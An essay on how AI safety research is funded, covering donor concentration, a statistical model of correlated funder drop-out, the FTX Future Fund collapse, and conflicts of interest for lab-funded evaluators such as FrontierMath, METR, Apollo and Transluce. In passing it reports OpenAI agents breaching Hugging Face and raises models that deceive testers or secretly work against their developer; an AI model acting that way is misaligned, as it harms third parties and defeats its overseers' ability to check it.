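Moskovitz and Tuna have since moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, so they cannot keep the profits for themselves. This removes the most obvious reason for suspicion, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. How much that matters depends on who controls the nonprofit and what it funds. If the proceeds went to global health, for example, safety researchers would gain nothing from a higher share price.

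Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that the organisation represents Anthropic's interests. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in the September interview reported by TNW. Coefficient's history supports him, since the organisation began funding AI safety years before Anthropic existed and the roughly $7 billion it has directed since 2014 came overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune.

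The balance could change if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A founder or employee of a private company may hold shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper but find them hard to sell. After a listing and any waiting period the company imposes on sales, that person can sell the shares on the open market or give them to a charity that sells them.

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. If they gave away 10 percent a year, that would be $37 billion, close to the $40 billion figure Berger now uses. This would equal the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

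The 10 percent figure is the weak point in this calculation. At OpenAI's March valuation, the OpenAI Foundation's shares would make up half or more of the $370 billion, and the foundation plans to give less than 1 percent of its stake in a year. If every donor in the estimate gave at the rate implied by the foundation's $1 billion plan and the $130 billion valuation of its stake, the total would be under $3 billion a year. Individual donors may well give faster, since many of Anthropic's staff believe that the next few years are decisive. But donors who have promised to give their shares away eventually could still give almost any amount in a given year.

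Nobody knows how much would go to safety research, either. Even 5 percent of $40 billion would be $2 billion, more than the entire field expected to receive in 2026. So far, Anthropic has directed its own corporate giving to other causes, committing $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits.

New donors from Anthropic could still help researchers who have been turned down elsewhere. One fashionable proposal would be less likely to satisfy hundreds of employees deciding separately than a single programme officer, and some of the employees know the technical work in detail. But they would all have worked for the same company and own the same shares, and they might take advice from the same few people. If the share price fell, all of them would have less to give at the same time.

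### Which donors are independent of frontier labs

None of the large private donors is fully independent. They differ in whether a frontier lab has any say over their grants and in how much of their wealth depends on one.

| Donor | Who controls the grants | Financial link to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | its own staff and leadership | mostly a Facebook fortune; its main donors moved an Anthropic stake to a nonprofit |
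| Schmidt Sciences | its staff, advised by outside reviewers | a fortune made at Google |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | a separate grant process, long paid for mainly by Tallinn, with Moskovitz contributing to the main 2026 round | both donors invested early in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | a board on which most directors also vote at OpenAI | almost all of its assets are OpenAI shares |
| Anthropic's founders and employees | each donor | largely Anthropic shares |

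Coefficient has the strongest claim to independence. No frontier lab appoints its leaders, and its main fortune came from Facebook, before today's AI companies mattered. It is not fully separate from the industry, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, builds large AI models, but it would not run out of money if OpenAI or Anthropic failed.

Schmidt Sciences also chooses its own grants. Its founder's wealth came from Google, which owns Google DeepMind. People in industry, universities and nonprofits advised Schmidt Sciences on its research agenda. A researcher who uses a Schmidt Sciences grant to test OpenAI's models is not being paid by OpenAI, but one who uses it to test Google's models has reason to ask how many Google shares the founder still owns.

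The OpenAI Foundation is a separate legal body with its own mission and staff, and it may fund people who disagree with OpenAI generously. Its ties to OpenAI may do little harm when it funds research on biosecurity or on other companies' models, but it should not be the only funder of a group whose main purpose is to check OpenAI. Anthropic employees who fund research will have similar ties to Anthropic for as long as they work there or hold its shares, although one who has left and sold all their shares could be as independent as any other wealthy donor.

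## How much stability additional funders add

A research group that fears a sudden loss of funding needs to know whether its donors are likely to stop paying at the same time. If they are, having two donors is little safer than having one.

### A simple model of a group's income

Suppose n funders pay equal shares of a group's annual budget, S. When the grants come up for renewal, each funder drops out with probability p. The correlation between any two funders' decisions, r, is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if the two funders always make the same choice.

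Each funder pays S/n with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p. The variance of its payment, which measures how widely the payment varies around its average, is (S/n)²p(1 − p). The variance of the group's whole income is the sum of these n variances plus a term for every pair of funders, because funders who drop out together make the swings larger. Counting each pair in both directions gives n(n − 1) terms, each equal to r(S/n)²p(1 − p). The total simplifies to:

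**S²p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]**

As the group adds funders, 1/n shrinks towards zero and the other term grows towards r. Adding funders can therefore remove the risk specific to each one, but not the risk they share. The average income is S(1 − p) however many funders there are.

A group with a budget of $2 million might have funders who each have a 20 percent chance of dropping out. The standard deviation of its income (the square root of the variance) is roughly how far income typically lands from its average. It is $0.8 million with one funder and $0.4 million with four independent ones. With four funders at a correlation of 0.5, it is about $0.63 million, and even a hundred such funders would reduce it only to $0.57 million.

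| Illustrative case | Standard deviation | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | $0.80 million | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Four equal, independent funders | $0.40 million | 0.2% | 18% | 59% |
| Four equal funders, r = 0.5 | $0.63 million | 10% | 19% | 40% |
| Independent funders paying 90%, 5% and 5% | $0.72 million | 0.8% | 20% | 49% |

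The percentages in the third row are calculated by assuming that all four funders make one common decision half the time and decide separately the other half. Other assumptions with the same correlation could give different percentages.

Having four independent funders almost removes a group's risk of losing everything, but it hardly changes the chance of losing half the budget, and the group will probably lose at least one funder. A group that spends mostly on salaries can shrink by a quarter and carry on. A group that needs its whole budget to function, perhaps because most of it pays for a computing cluster, would be safer with a single funder.

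Few groups receive equal amounts from all their funders. The same formula works for unequal amounts if n is the effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of the squared funding shares. For shares of 90, 5 and 5 percent, the squares add up to 0.815, so the effective number is about 1.2. Although the group has three funders, it still has a 20 percent chance of losing nine-tenths of its income.

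The model also understates the risk that newer funders will drop out, because it assumes they are as likely to do so as the anchor funder. OpenAI's Superalignment grants and AISI's Alignment Project have each had only one round. Manifund also cites the Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, which once announced $20 million a year for AI safety but seems never to have given it.

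Suppose the anchor funder has a 10 percent chance of dropping out and a newcomer has a 50 percent chance. If the newcomer replaces $1 million of the anchor's $2 million, the group's average income falls from $1.8 million to $1.4 million, while the standard deviation falls only from $0.60 million to $0.58 million. The group should use the newcomer's grant to build savings or start work it could stop if the grant ended, and keep the anchor's money for permanent staff.

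### The field's funders and a single group's funders

Manifund's estimates imply that the field's effective number of funders was about 1.8 in 2025 and should rise to 3.0 in 2026, or to 2.4 without the OpenAI Foundation's uncertain grants. Even with that improvement across the field, an individual organization can still depend on a single funder, as Resolution does.

If two equal funders each support ten of a field's twenty groups alone and one funder leaves, ten groups lose all their income and the other ten lose none. If both funders support all twenty, every group loses half its income, but none has to close that month. The effective number of funders is two in both cases. Shared funding gives more teams time to look for new money, but it also exposes all of them to every departure.

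A research group that needs to replace a grant also has fewer places to apply than there are funders. Only six of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Macroscopic finds most of its grants itself and does not answer most proposals. Coefficient has open calls for training and similar programmes and for founders of new organisations, but neither would suit a typical established research group.

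### Funders that may cut back together

Some funders with different names rely on the same donors. Moskovitz, who pays for 46 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Tallinn both back Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, in which part-time evaluators advise several donors at once. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes many small grants, has raised about $71 million in total, including $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient.

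These overlaps matter little for the field as a whole. Assigning the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons to the people behind it lowers the effective number of funders for 2026 only from 3.0 to about 2.9, because Coefficient is already so large. The overlap can matter more to a single group. If a group receives half its money from Coefficient and half from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Fund's backers split that grant as they split the whole round, then Moskovitz's fortune pays for 73 percent of the group's budget, and its effective number of funders is about 1.6 rather than 2.

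The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes its decisions separately from Coefficient, so its evaluators can recommend a group that Coefficient's staff have turned down. This protects against one programme officer's doubts, though it offers less protection against a fall in Moskovitz's wealth. Shared advisers can make funders' decisions less independent even when their money comes from different places. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and also advises Schmidt Sciences on its safety programme, so one person's low opinion of a research topic could count against it at both.

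| Event | Funders likely to cut back together | Funders with little direct exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna lose money or interest | Coefficient and, in part, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot | OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, governments |
| AI shares fall but other technology shares hold up | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and employees, frontier labs' own programmes | governments and, to a lesser extent, Coefficient |
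| All technology shares fall | most private funders | governments |
| A government changes its priorities | that government's institutes and research agencies | private funders |

Governments add the most stability as second funders because a fall in share prices usually won't end their grant programmes, though ministers or elections can. The Alignment Project is a partial exception, because a fall in AI share prices could reduce what its corporate partners give to any later round even if the British government's commitment stayed the same.

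Among private funders, the Astralis Foundation has tried hardest to avoid shared risks. Its donors come from several countries, none is dominant, and it refuses money from major AI companies, their employees and governments. But it takes no unsolicited requests, so a group can't simply decide to add it as a funder.

Future funding will probably depend even more on AI companies' shares. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price.

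Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* that Anthropic's shares then dropped well below the listing price within a week and lost another 8 percent on 25 November, while technology shares in general were also falling. Each 10 percent fall from the listing price takes about $11 billion off the value of the founders' promise, which is six times what the AI safety field expected to receive from all funders in 2026.

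There is no documented case of a funder cutting AI safety grants because of the November falls, and it would be surprising to see one so soon. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so much of the expected money was not yet available to give, and funders don't usually cancel grants they have already signed. Any effect will show up first as smaller new grants and slower renewals.

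An earlier fall in AI-related shares around the world, on 14 September 2026, had a more worrying cause. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had agreed. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* reports that an index of chip companies fell 6 percent and Meta fell more than 1.4 percent. Meta's smaller fall is very weak evidence, from one morning's trading, that Coefficient's Facebook fortune would suffer less than an AI fortune.

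TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just when the case for checking them became stronger. The September fall fits this pattern, since fear about safety helped cause it. A serious accident could cause a larger one.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Two funders can also cut back at the same time even when their finances have little in common. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, quickly became a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemic prevention in 2022. According to Longterm Wiki, the fund gave $132 million through 262 grants in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety, and grantees never received around $160 million in promised grants. Longterm Wiki is not a strong source, so these figures are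 best treated as rough.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned together and apologised in an open letter because the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Fortune, 2022). Grantees had no notice period and no final grant to help them wind down.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had no money invested in FTX. Yet within days of FTX's collapse, it paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. One reason it gave was that FTX's former grantees would now be looking for money, so it would receive more proposals and have to fund a smaller proportion of them. Another was that its own capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's shares had dropped.

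When a large funder disappears, its grantees apply to the remaining ones, which lowers every applicant's chances. Groups that never took money from FTX therefore had a harder time too. The rush of new applicants would have occurred even if the stock market had been rising. In the model, this makes r positive for any two funders who support the same kind of work, no matter how different their sources of wealth are.

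The correlation was still far from perfect. Open Philanthropy expected the pause to last about a month, kept making some urgent grants, honoured its existing commitments and offered its core grantees money to avoid damaging disruption. The pause mainly put groups waiting for a new Open Philanthropy grant at risk, since those partway through one were fairly safe.

Open Philanthropy's giving also held up better than its assets. It recommended over $650 million across all its causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. It had hoped to double the 2021 total but changed its plans midway through the year because the stock market was falling. Most of the 2022 grants probably came before FTX failed, so the total is little evidence of how Open Philanthropy's giving changed afterward. In March 2024 it wrote that its available assets had fallen by half and then regained half of the loss, which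 would leave them at about three-quarters of their earlier level. A donor that spends only a small part of its fortune each year can choose to keep giving through a fall of that size.

Some of FTX's grantees found help. Open Philanthropy invited applications from those working in its own areas, without promising to fund them. It records $753,162 for individuals who needed to change careers, and organisations received separate grants.

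Other grantees lost money they had already received as well as future income. FTX's bankruptcy estate asked for past donations back and collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. In the model, the worst a funder can do is pay nothing. That was too optimistic here, since even a group that had saved its FTX grant as a reserve could not be sure of keeping it.

### What happens when research grants stop

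Two studies of American universities measure how lost or late grants affected a much larger number of researchers. Tham, Staudt and Perlman (2024) studied late renewals of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. They compared people in the affected labs with people in labs with uninterrupted funding, both before and after the gap. Their data covered about 600 labs with one NIH grant and 1,200 labs with several.

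Tham and colleagues found that in labs with a single grant, a funding interruption of more than 30 days raised the share of people who were no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent. They found no such effect in labs with several grants. NIH did renew the interrupted grants, so people left even though the money was coming.

This is good evidence that a second grant protects a group's staff, but not that the grant has to come from a different funder, since a lab with several NIH grants still depends heavily on one agency. Overlapping grants from the same funder seem to be enough when a payment is late, but would help much less if the funder left the field. Labs with several grants may also be larger and have other resources that help them keep people.

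In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied larger losses. Using records of all research grants at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017, they found 61 narrow fields in which federal funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who depended on those fields with 16,700 people in fields that never had a large cut. The cuts were temporary and funding had not been declining beforehand, so they probably resulted from budget decisions rather than a lack of new ideas in those fields.

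| Outcome after a cut in the researcher's field | Average change |
|---|---|
| Researcher's federal funding | −28% |
| Researcher's total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, all researchers | +15%, which could be chance |
| Private funding, where private money was already common | +29%, weak evidence |
| Publications | −15% |
| Publications in basic research | −26% |

Federal money made up about 80 percent of these researchers' funding. If nothing had replaced it, a 28 percent fall in federal money would have reduced their total by about 22 percent. Their total actually fell by 14 percent, which suggests that other sources made up for roughly a third of the loss, though this is only a rough calculation from averages. The replacement was clearer in fields that already had private funders, which is a reason for researchers to find a second funder before they lose the first.

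Funding for the fields recovered in less than three years, but the researchers' own federal funding stayed lower. Babina and colleagues suggest that some researchers could not wait for the recovery because their students moved to other projects or their team turned to industry for money. If a funder pauses for two years and then returns, the people it wants to support may have left.

The drop in publications is the least certain of these results. It covers only biomedical journals, and it is no longer statistically significant once the calculation allows for similar outcomes among researchers in the same field. The drop in basic research remains significant after that adjustment. Output also shifted toward patents, with a researcher's chance of being named on one roughly doubling from a base of 0.23 percent a year.

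Lost funding is harder to replace in AI safety than in these fields. Most of the researchers in both studies worked at universities, which can sometimes cover a funding gap or offer teaching work. An AI safety nonprofit that depends on grants has no comparable support.

### Grant length, renewals and reserves

A group can make its income steadier without finding new funders, for example by asking for longer grants. If each renewal has a 20 percent risk of failing, a group that wants six years of funding from one-year grants has a 33 percent chance of winning the five renewals it needs. With three-year grants it needs only one renewal, so its chance is 80 percent. Funders may be more demanding about longer grants, which would reduce this advantage, but some of it would remain even if they were considerably more cautious.

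Grant end dates also affect stability. If four three-year grants all end in the same month, one bad year for technology shares could affect all four. If one ends every nine months, a bad year would affect one or two, and the others would keep paying while the group looked for replacements. Babina and colleagues found that after a cut, federal funding fell by about 20 percent for researchers whose grants were on average less than two years old, and by about 39 percent for those with older grants, who were more likely to need a renewal.

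Staggering grant renewals works best when funders tend to cut back at the same time, because the group then doesn't need all of them to renew in the same bad year. But it also means the group is always fundraising, and funders with one annual round may not be flexible about dates.

Reserves cover the gap between losing one grant and receiving another. Manifund's list of application times shows how long that gap can be. The last column applies the largest usual grant to the illustrative group with a $2 million budget.

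| Source | Usual size of grant | Time to a decision | How long the largest would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | 4 days |
| Falcon Fund, run through Manifund | $25,000 to $150,000 | about a week | 4 weeks |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | about 4 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, recently longer | 4 weeks |
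| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 trustworthy AI call | up to $5 million, sometimes more | no winners announced more than 5 months after the deadline | 2.5 years |

The fast grants are far too small to sustain a group that spends $2 million a year, and the grants that are large enough arrive slowly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants fall between the two. About 40 people can each approve grants from a personal budget of $400,000 to $500,000 without waiting for the main round. Even so, the group would be wise to keep about six months of spending, or $1 million, in reserve.

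Unlike an extra funder, a reserve still helps when all funders cut back at once. But groups can't easily build one from grants that pay only for agreed work, and grants paid in arrears, like AISI's, use up savings. The best source is general support from a donor who is willing to let the money sit in a bank account. For most groups, that donor is most likely to be their anchor funder.

### Matching conditions and the cost of applying

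Some donors promise money only if others give too. Tallinn's $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons depended on other funders giving $10 million. Such a condition is a reasonable way to persuade hesitant donors to commit when each is waiting for someone else to pay. That round is now expected to distribute about $45 million, up from an original estimate of $15 million to $25 million, though the condition may have had little to do with the increase.

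Matching conditions make a group's funding from one source depend on its funding from another. Suppose a group expects $1 million from each of two independent funders, and each has a 20 percent chance of dropping out. The chance of losing both is 4 percent. If one of them will pay only when the other does, the chance rises to 20 percent, the same as with a single funder. A group can reduce this risk by asking the matching donor to match money from any source, including many small donors, instead of naming one partner.

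Applying and reporting to each additional funder also takes time. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed under Manifund, finished distributing $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications, an average of about $30,000 each. If each application had taken two working days, the applicants' time would have been worth about $640,000 at Timaeus's cost per staff position. The true figure may be much lower, since some forms take less than an hour, but larger grants usually require more work and then separate reports to each funder.

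Shared applications reduce the work of applying to several funders. Lightcone Commons imports proposals from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so a researcher can reach several donors with one document. It charges donors a fee of 5 percent on top of their grants, which is small compared with the work of rewriting each proposal. But the donors see the same text and much the same evaluations, so a proposal that fails to convince one of them is more likely to fail with the rest.

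## Conflicts of interest and the rules that limit them

An AI company can be a useful extra funder, but a group that takes its money and also tests its models has a conflict of interest. The group's findings may still be sound. Company money can distort them only in certain ways, each of which requires conditions that exist only in some projects.

### How company money can change a finding

A frontier lab that pays university groups to test whether its model deceives users could fund only groups whose tests rarely catch deception. Each paper would be honest, but together they would make the model look safer than it is. This would work only if the lab could guess the results from applicants' earlier work and no other funder paid for stricter tests. The best protection is a contract that lets an outside panel choose the groups. OpenAI says it accepted such an arrangement when it gave money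 to the Alignment Project.

A lab that can review papers before publication can also skew the published results. If twenty groups run the test, ten find deception, and the lab holds back five of those ten papers, readers see fifteen papers, five of which report deception, so the rate looks like 33 percent instead of 50. This happens only if the lab's approval depends on the result and readers don't know about the missing papers. Thinking Machines Lab's open-ended approval clause could allow this. A safer contract would give the company a fixed time to comment, perhaps 30 days, and let it remove only certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets.

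Secrecy terms can mislead readers even when a paper appears on time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Evaluators also impose their own limits. METR tells its staff not to comment on labs on the basis of non-public information, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). An evaluator who knows privately that a lab's public claim is misleading may therefore have to stay silent. This creates bias if the hidden facts would change a reader's mind and the reader can't tell that anything is missing. Researchers can limit the damage by insisting on the right to name their funder, publish the main terms and show where the company removed something.

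The hope of another grant or a job can create a conflict of interest even without a contract. Anthropic has hired more than a third of its past fellows, so a fellow with an alarming result may wonder whether publishing it will hurt their chances of being hired. Such hopes would bias the work only if the fellow believes, rightly or wrongly, that the company punishes bad news, and if the research leaves room for judgement, for example about when to stop looking for faults. Paying the whole grant in advance helps, as does having outsiders decide on renewals. A temporary ban on taking a job at the company afterwards would also help, though it would defeat one purpose of a fellowship. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its rules for outside assessors.

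Access to models can influence researchers who take no money. METR and Redwood's investigation of the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was planned to take two days at OpenAI but took six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Reuters reports that they then changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

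This evidence is unusually direct because the investigators themselves described the pressure. A lab's power to end access after an unwelcome report would bias an evaluator that had no other way to do its work. A contract can guarantee access for a fixed period whatever the results. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

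### Evidence from drug and device studies

Medicine has much more data than AI safety on whether company-funded studies reach different results. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) searched four research databases for papers that quantitatively compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Each paper in their review was itself a survey of many studies. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* puts the number of papers at 75.

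Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that a treatment worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured the treatment, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Nineteen papers had examined how far companies exaggerate the size of a benefit, but they reported their data too differently for the reviewers to combine them.

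The higher success rate could arise without bias, because companies may pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work. That explanation fits less well with the review's finding that company-sponsored studies were 0.83 times as likely as independent ones to draw conclusions that agreed with their own data. If 90 of every 100 independent studies did so, about 75 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would. Choosing promising drugs gives nobody a reason to describe the data inaccurately. However, the 0.83 estimate comes from only six papers, and its confidence interval, 0.70 to 0.98, nearly includes 1, which would mean no difference.

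Lundh and colleagues also concluded that standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, could not explain the pattern. A trial can pass these checks and still favour its sponsor if it compares a new drug with too small a dose of an old one. In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said a sponsor can influence results through the framing of questions and the design of studies.

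The closest parallel in AI safety is a company-funded test of the company's own model. A good result helps the sponsor sell its product, and the researcher has many choices to make, such as which situations to try when testing for deception, how hard to push the model and what counts as a lie. The parallel is weak for much other safety research. The economists who study memory design with money from the Alignment Project are not testing a product, and it is hard to say what kind of theorem would favour OpenAI.

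AI companies can also gain from alarming results. A lab that presents itself as careful may benefit from a study that finds dangers in every company's models, and the study may support rules that the lab's rivals would find harder to meet. The direction of any bias is therefore harder to predict than in a drug trial. Repeating a study is also much cheaper than repeating a drug trial if the model is sold to the public, since another group can send it the same prompts within days. Outside researchers cannot do that with an unreleased model, so the medical evidence is most worrying for research that depends on special access.

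### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

In late 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Journalists wrote that AI companies could not train their models on the problems, which were unpublished. The best models solved less than 2 percent. That December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent.

Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch AI did not reveal that OpenAI had paid for its math benchmark until the day OpenAI presented o3. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. A contractor for Epoch AI then publicly complained that contributors had not known about OpenAI's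 role.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to much of the data. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath data mattered more than its funding of the benchmark. It had a large share of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Even without training on them, it could have tested several versions of a model and kept the one that scored best, which would make the score a poor guide to performance on new problems. OpenAI said that it did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3, and the short time between the benchmark's creation and o3's announcement makes this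 plausible. But when readers first saw the score, they had no chance to consider whether OpenAI's access had affected it.

Epoch AI's main technical safeguard was a hold-out set, a group of problems whose solutions it kept from OpenAI so that it could check scores independently. This was a sensible precaution, but the set was still unfinished when the dispute began.

Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that when it announced its partnership with OpenAI, it had still not explained who owned the data and who could see it. It promised to give future contributors that information before they took part and to disclose company funding publicly from the start. It also said that OpenAI had commissioned more problems, harder than the originals.

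There is no evidence that OpenAI's money changed any of the problems. But the secrecy clause damaged trust in a useful piece of work, and letting Epoch AI disclose the funding would probably have done OpenAI very little harm. Epoch AI may now be better able to insist on a right to disclose. Its *Support us* page records $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, which makes it less dependent on AI companies, though more dependent on the anchor funder.

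### METR's refusal of company money

METR tests whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, so taking money from those developers would be a clear conflict of interest. METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. An older fundraising post by its founder, Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, seems to describe a looser rule that excluded only senior decision-makers and kept employees' donations below half of METR's funding.

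METR accepts what it describes as significant free use of the companies' models. A lab that provides tokens for a test of its own model is much like a carmaker supplying a car for a crash test. But METR also uses free tokens that it would otherwise have to buy for its general research and engineering. Anthropic budgets $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing and other research costs. At that rate, computing for METR's technical staff of about two dozen would cost more than $4 million a year. The real figure could be much higher, since testing agents on long tasks uses many tokens. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so METR could probably afford to pay for at least its ordinary use. Paying would end the subsidy, but METR would still need the labs' permission to test unreleased models.

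In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged that METR had an indirect conflict of interest through its donors. Protos summarised the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not check it. According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient, and these support METR, which reviews Anthropic's safety. Bass called for a congressional investigation, and his post drew nearly 5 million views.

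Moskovitz replied that the couple's foundation held all the shares and that they brought "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger wrote that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. One commenter was unconvinced and pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive.

The size of the stake supports Bass's argument. Protos cites an upper limit of 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would have been worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. That is slightly less than the $10.1 billion in total assets that the Good Ventures Foundation reported in its latest available tax filing. But METR's findings would suffer only if METR relied on this money and its staff expected to lose some of it after a harsh review. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures,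 although the list is incomplete.

Bass may have objected to the wrong donors. METR names Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors, and both have backers who invested early in Anthropic. These links are real but weak, because METR has many donors and none of them depends on a favourable review for their wealth. METR already promises that if it cannot remove a conflict, it will disclose it in the relevant report. It could answer much of the complaint with very little effort by naming the donors who hold shares in the company under review, provided donors agreed to tell METR what they own.

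In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and says it wants evaluation to resemble larger, established industries. Financial auditors take fees from the companies they audit, but they also work under professional rules, legal liability and public regulators. AI evaluators are subject to much less of each.

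### What embedded evaluators may publish

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the private talks, reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval rights over whole reports.

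In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). The published terms differ considerably.

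| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | risks, incidents and safety practices | the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Company approval to publish | not needed | needed | not needed for the report, but OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can prove it | not needed for the report |
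| What the company can keep out | narrowly defined redactions | potentially the whole review | confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about it | can challenge redactions publicly | not announced | can explain how redactions affect the conclusions | can say whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

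METR has the strongest terms at Anthropic. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. But Anthropic decides which evaluators get such rights. SecureBio is on the lowest of three levels, where evaluators need approval to publish, and Anthropic will consider better terms after the current review. SecureBio therefore has a reason to make a good impression during the review, when its independence matters.

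Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the most serious gap. Embedded evaluators are valuable largely because they can see models that outsiders can't, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had learned to hide its mistakes from testers, it could not tell the public. The full findings would go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes at the company. This is a real safeguard, but the public has to trust the committee.

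Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays its computing costs and approves its staff. Transluce has promised to report which requests for more access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This would help readers judge how much the evaluators were unable to see.

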